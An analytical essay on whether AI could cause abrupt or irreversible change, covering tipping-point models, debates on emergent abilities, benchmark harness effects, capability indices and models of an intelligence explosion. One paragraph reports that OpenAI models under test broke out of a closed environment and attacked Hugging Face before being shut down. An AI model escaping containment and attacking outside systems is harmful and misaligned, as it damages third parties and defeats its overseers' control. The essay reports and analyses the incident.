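# Evaluating claims that AI will cause abrupt or irreversible change

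## What does it mean to say that AI could cause an abrupt or irreversible shift?

Some researchers and company leaders expect artificial intelligence (AI) to push society, or AI development itself, past a threshold after which change becomes very fast, very hard to undo, or both. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam described an early version of this idea in 1958, when he recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about progress that seemed to approach a "singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he called the resulting runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Scientists who study lakes, ice sheets and economies have developed more exact terms for describing thresholds, and using those terms makes claims about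 AI easier to test.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the podcaster Ti Morse that "we're now, like, in the singularity" in *Sam Altman* (2026), an episode released on 25 July. ABC News reported the remark in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in the "foothills" of the singularity, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred the term "the AI exponential".

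The claim that AI could cause an abrupt or irreversible shift can't be tested as it stands, because nobody can tell what would count against it. ABC News described the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* defined it as the point at which people can no longer predict or control the technology. For Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whose 2005 book made the word popular, it is when humans and computers essentially merge, around 2045. A laboratory could have software that improves itself while forecasters still predict its progress well and humans remain separate from computers. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) collected nine meanings from the literature, and two of them conflict. A slowdown next year would refute a singularity defined as accelerating change, but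 would confirm one defined as the inflexion point at which growth stops accelerating and begins to slow.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity". He tried several definitions, including loss of human control and an intellect beyond any person's, and judged that current AI met none of them. His judgments are quick and partly matters of opinion, but each definition at least gave him something to check.

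Altman's podcast remark is not a forecast, but he made some dated predictions in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), such as that systems in 2026 would work out novel insights. Those predictions concern what AI can do. About the threshold itself, he wrote that "we are past the event horizon", but also that the singularity comes "bit by bit" along "one smooth curve". According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, Altman again denied in the 2026 interview that any single moment was the tipping point. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, observed that on this view every new capability can be taken as another sign that the singularity has arrived.

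A plain exponential curve has no threshold, but people anywhere on it can feel that they are at a critical point. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve, the path looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. A quantity that doubles every year is always twice what it was a year ago and half what it will be a year from now. This is true at every date, so the feeling of being at a critical point is not evidence of one.

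### A model with two resting states

One equation is enough to show what that is:

dx/dt = x − x³ + a

Here x is the state of some system, dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, and a is a pressure from outside. The equation is a teaching device, not a model of AI. The term x is a reinforcing feedback that pushes the system further from zero on whichever side it already lies. The term −x³ is a stabilising feedback that pushes it back towards zero, weakly when x is near zero and strongly when x is far from it.

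When a is zero, the system can rest at −1, 0 or 1. The states at −1 and 1 are stable. If x moves from −1 to −0.9, for example, dx/dt becomes −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, so x moves back toward −1. Zero is the dividing line between the two stable states, because any small move away from it grows.

Suppose x starts in the lower state and a rises very slowly. Every resting state satisfies a = x³ − x. On the lower side, this expression reaches its maximum of 2/(3√3), or about 0.385, at x ≈ −0.577, where its slope, 3x² − 1, is zero. Once a exceeds that maximum, the lower resting state no longer exists, and x climbs to the upper one. If a then falls again, x stays high until a drops below about −0.385, where by symmetry the upper state disappears.

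| Pressure a | Where x rests if it began in the lower state | Where x rests if it began in the upper state |
|---|---|---|
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.09 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state. In the model, this threshold is at a = 0.385. A *regime shift* is a large and lasting change in how a system behaves, such as the model's move from −0.63 to 1.16. *Hysteresis* means that undoing a change requires pushing conditions back past the point where it happened. In the model, a rise of 0.01 in a was enough to set off the shift, but a must fall by 0.77, from one threshold to the other, to undo it. Water is similar in that it can cool below 0 °C before it freezes, while ice melts at 0 °C.

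A regime shift can happen without a tipping point. In the equation dx/dt = a − x, the state x follows the pressure a. If a doubles and stays there, x settles at double its old value, and if a returns to its old value, so does x. Suppose AI became ten times cheaper and firms used ten times as much of it. That would be a large and lasting change, but if the price went back up, usage would fall again because no feedback would hold it in place.

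*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, reserves the term "tipping point" for cases that combine self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence, and sets a minimum strength for the feedback. The loop gain, g, is the amount of further change that one unit of change produces in each round of the loop, so Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t). When g is 0.9, an initial push of one unit leads to a total change of ten units. When g is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone adds more than a hundred units. Melting Arctic sea ice is an example of the weaker kind of feedback. The paper cites data showing that one degree of warming removes enough ice to add another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. Taken alone, a loop of that strength would turn one degree of warming into a total of between 1.4 and 2 degrees.

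The same test applies to the observation that AI now helps to build AI. Altman's essay calls this feedback loop "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". The loop's existence does not show whether it is strong enough to sustain an intelligence explosion.

### Slow pressure, speed and shocks

In the case described so far, pressure rose slowly until a resting state vanished. Researchers call this bifurcation-induced tipping. A bifurcation is a point where a small change in conditions alters which states a system can settle in. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) describes two other routes, in which the system leaves its original state even though that state never disappears.

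Noise-induced tipping comes from random shocks. When a is 0.20, the lower state is at x = −0.88 and the dividing line is at −0.21, so a shock has to move x by 0.67 to cross it. When a is 0.38, the gap is only 0.11. A shock that the system withstood last year can therefore tip it this year if a has risen, and an observer who looks only at the shock will misjudge why the system tipped.

Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change faster than the system can follow. If all three resting states slide downwards together at speed v, and y is the system's position relative to them, then dy/dt = y − y³ + v. This is the earlier equation with speed in place of pressure. The system keeps up as long as v is below about 0.385. At higher speeds, if the slide goes on long enough, the system falls behind, crosses the dividing line and ends in the upper state, even though the lower state still exists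 throughout.

Some warnings about AI concern how fast it is advancing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, wrote in August 2026 that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing", as quoted by Axios. If he is right, the same technology spread over a longer period might not do such damage, so slowing down would help. Slowing down helps much less if the danger lies in AI capability crossing a threshold, because it would only delay the crossing. If a shock could push a system over a threshold, the remedy is to keep the system further from it. These differences also matter for detection, because the statistical early-warning signals that climate scientists look for are based on a system slowly approaching a bifurcation.

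### Abruptness and irreversibility as separate claims

An abrupt shift can still take a long time. Abrams and colleagues point out that an ice sheet may take millennia to collapse, which is abrupt compared with the time it took to form but slow compared with a human life. In the model, when a rises from 0.38 to 0.39, x takes about 25 units of time to go from −0.63 to zero, then fewer than two more to reach 1. An observer would see very little change for most of that period. It is also possible to prevent the shift after a crosses the threshold. It takes about 24 units for x to pass −0.21, and if someone brings a back to 0.20 before then, the system returns to where it came from.

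A sudden change doesn't have to last. Some physical transitions happen at the same point in both directions, without hysteresis. Lohmann also describes systems that move far from their only resting state after a push and then return to it, though he concedes that it is hard to say how far a system must move for this to count as tipping. A change can therefore be abrupt, irreversible, both or neither, and people make claims of all four kinds about AI.

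| | Hard or impossible to reverse | Reversible at a bearable cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Abrupt** | Machines that design better machines soon leave human intelligence far behind (Good's intelligence explosion). | Employers cut staff because they expect AI to do the work, and rehire when it falls short. |
| **Gradual** | AI reshapes life step by step, each step feels manageable, and there is no way back (Altman's gentle singularity). | Companies redesign their workflows around AI one at a time, and could change them back. |

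Evidence that AI will cause abrupt change does little to show that the change will be irreversible, and vice versa. Good's argument is about speed. He added the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so even he did not think an intelligence explosion alone would mean losing control. In his essay, Altman bases irreversibility on the metaphor of an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, and offers no argument for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same metaphor in remarks reprinted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, saying that someone who falls into a black hole crosses the boundary while everything still seems the same. If AI resembles that, the fact that daily life seems normal doesn't prove that the change can still be reversed, or that it can't. Anyone who claims that we have already crossed the boundary should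 explain what can no longer be undone.

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. The incident was sudden but only partly reversible, since shutting down the models stopped their activity without undoing the break-in.

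### What a testable claim has to state

Specifying the six items below makes a statement like Altman's precise enough to be proven false. The right-hand column gives an example, with numbers invented only to show the form.

| Item | What it must settle | An example that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| System | What shifts: one company, an industry, a country or the world | Research at one AI company |
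| Measured variable | What an outsider would record, and how | The time its models need to gain ten points on a fixed set of tests |
| Threshold | The value of which condition, with what else held constant | AI completes 90% of research tasks unaided, with staff and computing power unchanged |
| Feedback | What carries the change on, and how strongly | Better models speed up research enough that each ten-point gain takes less time than the one before |
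| Timescale | How long the shift takes, and by when it should happen | The time falls from twelve months to one within two years of the threshold, and before 2031 |
| Reversal | Who could undo the change, by what means and at what cost | The board could halt the work within a day by cutting off computing power, at the price of a year's revenue |

The threshold is the hardest part of such a claim to specify. Abrams and colleagues note that the stability of the Amazon rainforest depends on at least four conditions, including temperature and the extent of deforestation, so the critical value of each depends on the others. Similarly, a threshold for AI, such as the share of research that is automated, is incomplete unless the claim also specifies the supply of chips, money and people.

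Claims about AI most often leave out the last item. In the tipping literature, "irreversible" has a weaker meaning than in ordinary speech. Lohmann uses it for transitions that take a finite push to undo, possibly a larger one than caused them. Whether such a change is permanent depends on who can push and how far. If the people in charge of the model system can lower a to zero but no further, x stays at 1 and the shift is permanent for them, even though the equation allows it to be reversed at lower values of a. Marcus wrote that we can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that greed is the main reason we do not. A claim that an AI-driven change is irreversible could be true either because people can't shut the AI off or because they are unwilling to give up what they gain from it.

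## When a model's ability jumps, is the jump real or an effect of measurement?

People often cite a sudden rise in a test score as evidence that AI has crossed a threshold. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI, called it a "meaningful step change" in a statement printed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A sudden rise can mean that the model changed abruptly. It can also occur when a model improves smoothly but the scoring rule doesn't reflect most of the improvement until late, or when testers change how they run the test, which can raise the score of an unchanged model. Even a real jump in ability is not necessarily a tipping point, because a tipping point depends on feedback, which a test score does not measure.

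### The claim of 2022 and the reply of 2023

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper plots test scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. On one arithmetic test, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. The paper calls this pattern a phase transition, a term from physics for changes such as freezing.

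Extrapolating from smaller models to larger ones can fail badly. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design or training objective caused the failure. Google's PaLM, which was trained with about eight times as much compute, later beat chance without the redesign they had suggested.

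In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rules had created most of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let p be the chance that a model gets one token right, and L the number of tokens it must get right to earn the mark. If errors are independent, then

chance of a correct answer = p^L

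A model's ability can appear to jump because of how its answers are scored. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens counts only if every token is right, the model's chance of success is about p^L. When p rises smoothly with the size of the model, p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested this explanation by rescoring the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens, and the jumps disappeared. With more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance under the original rule. The paper also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none.

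Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains. On six tasks, they found that the probability models gave to the right answer improved while scores were still near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete, since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a long string of tokens to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring can also produce jumps, because a model gets no credit until it gives the correct option the highest probability. They rescored one family of models with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth, and those jumps disappeared too.

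### A task of fifty steps

The same arithmetic applies to any long task in which a single mistake causes failure. Suppose a system must get all 50 steps of a task right.

| Success rate on each step | Average number of failed steps in 50 | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

Between the first row and the last, the success rate on each step rises by a tenth, while the completion rate rises more than a hundredfold. Someone who tried the 90% system on 100 such tasks would have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might well report that the system lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the formula is only approximate, because real errors are not independent. Errors may cluster on a few hard steps, and some systems repair their mistakes. A system that fails 10% of steps but fixes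 half of those failures ends up with 95% of steps correct, which puts it in the second row.

A jump of this kind can still matter. A proof with one false step proves nothing, and a program with one wrong line may not run. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects that the number of wrong tokens tracks exact-match accuracy poorly, and that exact matches are probably what people care about. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci give an example in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025, since updated). A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 has only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. A smooth measure can therefore also mislead, by giving credit for useless answers.

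Smooth progress in a skill can also cause an abrupt change in how people use it. Consider a firm that hands over a 50-step task only when the system succeeds more than half the time. At 98% success per step, the system completes the task 36% of the time, so the firm hands over nothing. At 99% per step, it completes the task 61% of the time, and the firm may hand over everything. The firm's managers could in principle see this coming by tracking the success rate on single steps, but they would have to measure it very precisely, because if they mistook 98% for 99% they would forecast a completion rate of 61% when the true rate is 36%. Steady improvement can also produce a series of these jumps, each on longer tasks than the last. At 99% per step, a system completes a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time, and it needs 99.9% per step to reach 61%.

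### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Later work found jumps that remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models repeatedly during training and compared their scores with their loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On two collections of exam questions, performance improved only once the loss fell below a certain value. This held for accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer.

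Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Berti and colleagues describe, offer an explanation that fits both views. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each of several sizes on tasks such as counting and addition, varying the random starting point. Near the critical size, the models fell into two groups, one that failed and one that succeeded. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose smoothly. A company that trains only one large model at each size will therefore see a jump, even though training 200 would show a gradual rise in the success rate. In a related experiment on exam questions, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score and still found two distinct groups. Gu and colleagues (2025) also found sharp transitions in a continuous measure when they mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text and tested how well models of different sizes learned the facts.

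Sun and Wang (2025) reached nearly the opposite result using public data, again according to Berti and colleagues. They analysed 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. This is evidence against the idea that language models in general acquire an ability at one particular size. It is much weaker evidence against jumps in individual models, because many jumps at different sizes average out to a gentle slope.

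The scoring critique explains many of the cases from 2022, but some jumps are real in the sense that they persist under continuous measures. The best evidence for these jumps comes from small models and narrow tasks, so it is uncertain how far it applies to the largest systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that score curves can't settle the matter. They think researchers must show that the network has reorganised internally into a simpler mechanism that explains the new behaviour.

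### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

Most of these studies relate ability to model size or training progress, but claims about AI thresholds usually concern dates. The most striking recent jump over time is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game, while the best model at the test's release in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in September.

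The scoring is far from linear. Each level of a game is scored as (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a fairly efficient human needed and a is the number the AI took. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%, though testers stop a run at five times the human number of actions. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total, and the player has to finish it to reach the second. A model that completes only the first level of every game scores at most 6.7%.

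These rules would make even gradual improvement look sudden, but squaring is probably not the main reason for the rise. ARC Prize observed that once a frontier model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. So the scores rose mostly because the models could solve more levels. That is a substantial gain, but we can't tell from the scores whether it came from a new ability or from a gradual improvement that eventually became enough to get past the early levels.

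Results also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can see and remember. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes for itself. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old messages instead. In September, ARC Prize ran Astra both ways.

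| Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning and summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but it reasonably argues that customers use its models with these settings on. ARC Prize argues that the standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, and that a truly general intelligence should cope with it. The technology news site TNW published a widely repeated comparison of 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then found in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores came from different harnesses.

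The best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months with the same harness, so the jump is not just an effect of the harness. But the harness does make the size of the jump uncertain, because these results don't show what the March models would have scored if they had kept their reasoning. A trial in the spring suggests that the answer could vary greatly by game. With a harness that researchers had built by hand, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Even within the standard harness, Astra oddly scored higher with its reasoning switched off (35.2%) than with it set to low (17.5%).

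ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in capabilities but declined to call it artificial general intelligence. It pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### What a combined index shows

An index that combines many tests depends less on the quirks of any one of them. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and assume that

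score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α describes how steeply scores on that test rise. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model three units below the difficulty scores 5%, and successive gains of one unit take it to 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. Constant progress in capability therefore looks slow, then fast, then slow again on any single test.

Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. This lets them compare two models that never took the same test, by using other models that took both models' tests. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

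On this scale, recent progress has been close to steady. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5, a gain of about 16 points a year. Epoch's trend line for frontier models since September 2024 rises by 14 points a year. Both figures are averages over a year or more, so they could hide a burst lasting a few months. But they show no sign that AI as a whole leapt forward in 2026 as the ARC-AGI-3 scores did.

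The index can hide a jump in one skill because it reduces everything a model can do to a single number. If a model became much better only at exploring unfamiliar games, its ECI would hardly change. Ho and colleagues also warn that their tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism. A straight line on the index can still mean large changes in what models can do. They found that each unit of capability multiplies a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, so the yearly gain they measured corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long.

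Ho and colleagues found that frontier progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their original scale. However, on simulated data with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. If progress really sped up in 20 periods out of 100 and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so most of its alarms would be wrong. A similar change in time horizons gives the 2024 finding some independent support.

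### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, which includes the company's own tests, earlier models lay close to a straight line and Mythos Preview lay well above it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a Substack essay, sets out the competing readings. Anthropic's estimate of how much progress had sped up depended heavily on where it placed the bend in the line. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

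The second figure is based on little more than two models released two months apart. The essay estimates from the graph that the gain was about eight points, which would normally have taken six months. Eight points in two months is 48 points a year, but the rate would have been 24 if Anthropic had announced the same model two months later. The size of the gain is better evidence than the slope because it doesn't depend on the announcement date.

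The writer Ramez Naam disputed even the size of the jump. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. However, he used a Claude model to do the conversion, and the essay notes that at least one older model's score on his graph doesn't match the public figure. A company may also do unusually well on tests it designed. That would exaggerate its lead over rivals, but it would not easily explain why one Anthropic model stood out from the company's other models.

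A single large gain is also different from a faster trend. Mythos Preview may belong to a new, larger class of model, and moving to a larger size would raise capability once without making later progress faster. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. This is consistent with a one-off gain, but it is weak evidence because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so did not extend the frontier.

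Given the months that followed, a lasting fourfold acceleration across the industry looks improbable. At 67 points a year, the frontier would have gained about 28 points between April and September, but Epoch's public index gained 17 in the thirteen months to September. The two scales are not identical, but that probably doesn't explain so wide a gap. A much smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. The essay, written before those months had passed, also judged Mythos Preview a likely outlier. Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research rather than help from AI. If so, the model was a real advance for the company, but not a sign that AI had begun to drive its own progress.

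## Under what conditions would AI-driven research keep accelerating?

I. J. Good predicted that machines designing better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. Each new machine may be a better researcher than the last, but it also faces a harder problem, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Progress therefore keeps speeding up only if the machines' research ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements, which Good took for granted.

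### From Good's argument to a growth rate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and later doublings take even less time.

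To put this in general terms, let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed set of computers can do when running it. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of A = c × L × A^(−b)

where c is a constant and b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed staff, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^b, so a company has to keep hiring to keep up its pace. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in step with software, so L = kA, where k is another constant, and the equation becomes

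growth rate of A = ck × A^(1 − b)

The 1 in the exponent comes from the extra labour, and the −b comes from ideas becoming harder to find. As software improves, growth gets faster if b is less than 1 and slower if b is more than 1.

Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the *returns to research*, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this model r = 1/b, because the first equation makes A proportional to cumulative research to the power 1/b. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a month.

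| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 4.8 months | 24.6 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | half a day | 2.7 months |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times never add up to more than 9.2 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good at that point. That can't happen, so r must fall, or some other part of the model must fail, before then.

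Progress that is slowing down can still be fast. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They expect full automation to give AI companies the equivalent of millions of top researchers, and guess that this might cut the doubling time to a month or two. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but the first five take 300 days in total and make software 32 times as efficient. An r below 1 would rule out lasting acceleration but still allow an abrupt jump in pace when automation arrives.

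### Estimates of r from past research

We can already estimate r from human research, because ideas get harder to find there too. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. One study of algorithms of all kinds found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year between 1970 and 2014. This gives an r of about 4, although Eth and Davidson warn that this figure is especially doubtful. Their other estimates come from Epoch AI.

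| Field | Estimated r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant of Epoch's five to advanced AI. It ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both slowing and accelerating progress. Epoch measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores any change in their quality. The estimate also describes how efficiently AI systems can be trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently trained systems run.

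Eth and Davidson think r could be up to twice as high as these estimates once improvements made after training are included, such as software that lets a model use tools. They think it could double again because new abilities matter more than cheaper versions of old ones. This gives them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power, whereas an explosion driven by software alone would have only a fixed stock of chips.

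At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long. The final range therefore doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate. The adjustments are also judgement calls large enough to decide the result. If fixed hardware lowered the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 by 30%, it would fall below 1 without the two upward adjustments. Eth and Davidson call an explosion "at least decently likely" and say that nobody can be confident either way.

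They also accept that r must eventually reach zero, since there is a limit to what any fixed set of computers can do. They see no reason for that limit to be just above human level. People were the first animals clever enough to do science, and are probably not the cleverest possible. The first systems to automate AI research will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

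In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated that a software intelligence explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten. In the paper's forum version, they called their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and said they put little faith in its specific numbers. One of them conceded in a comment on the paper that the limits to software are so uncertain that the model should probably give more weight to very large explosions.

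### Whether returns could stay high for long enough

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the evidence is far too weak to support the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, which its best-known philosophical defenders have not supplied. He doesn't call the claim impossible.

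One of his reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose eighteenfold as its productivity fell by the same factor. But the same history suggests r was well above 1. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort doubled just over four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates, about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though they suspect these are somewhat too high. Ideas can get much harder to find without bringing r below 1, because r already accounts for the growing difficulty.

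Thorstad is more convincing when he argues that growth would have to continue for a long time. In 1960 a well-known model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if its growth continued to accelerate. The model matched the growth of its day, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, the philosopher David Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person to support the idea that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines. Thorstad replied that a single example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, shows little about later stages.

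Estimates of r draw on more data than that. The efficiency of image recognition doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022, or roughly 13 times. But computing power was also growing during that period, and an average over the decade could hide a decline towards the end.

Thorstad's argument from performance scores is less convincing. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction, and he concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in those odds. The feedback loop also depends on how much research the machines do, and twice as many copies of the same system can do more research without any of them being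 more intelligent.

A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper objected that standard economic models can produce growth that reaches infinity in a finite time even when ideas get much harder to find. They do so if AI can perform most useful tasks and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. A respondent accepted that diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, because one can always assume growth strong enough to overcome them. The paper calls for a good argument that these stronger assumptions are true. The estimates of r are an attempt to supply one, but they range from below 1 to above 1.

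### Computing power for experiments

In the model so far, doubling the research labour doubles the research. But AI research also requires computing power to test ideas. If a lab adds a million automated researchers but no extra chips, most of them may have nothing to run their experiments on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, described this problem with an *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily labour can take the place of computing power. If the two matter equally at the start, effective research is

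F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is computing power for experiments and L is labour. With K fixed at 1, the value of σ makes a great difference.

| Labour L | Effective research when σ = 0.5 | Effective research when σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

When σ is below 1, extra labour cannot raise research above a ceiling, which is 2 in this example. An explosion would then require software progress to accelerate even if research effort stayed constant. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and the outcome depends on the returns to research.

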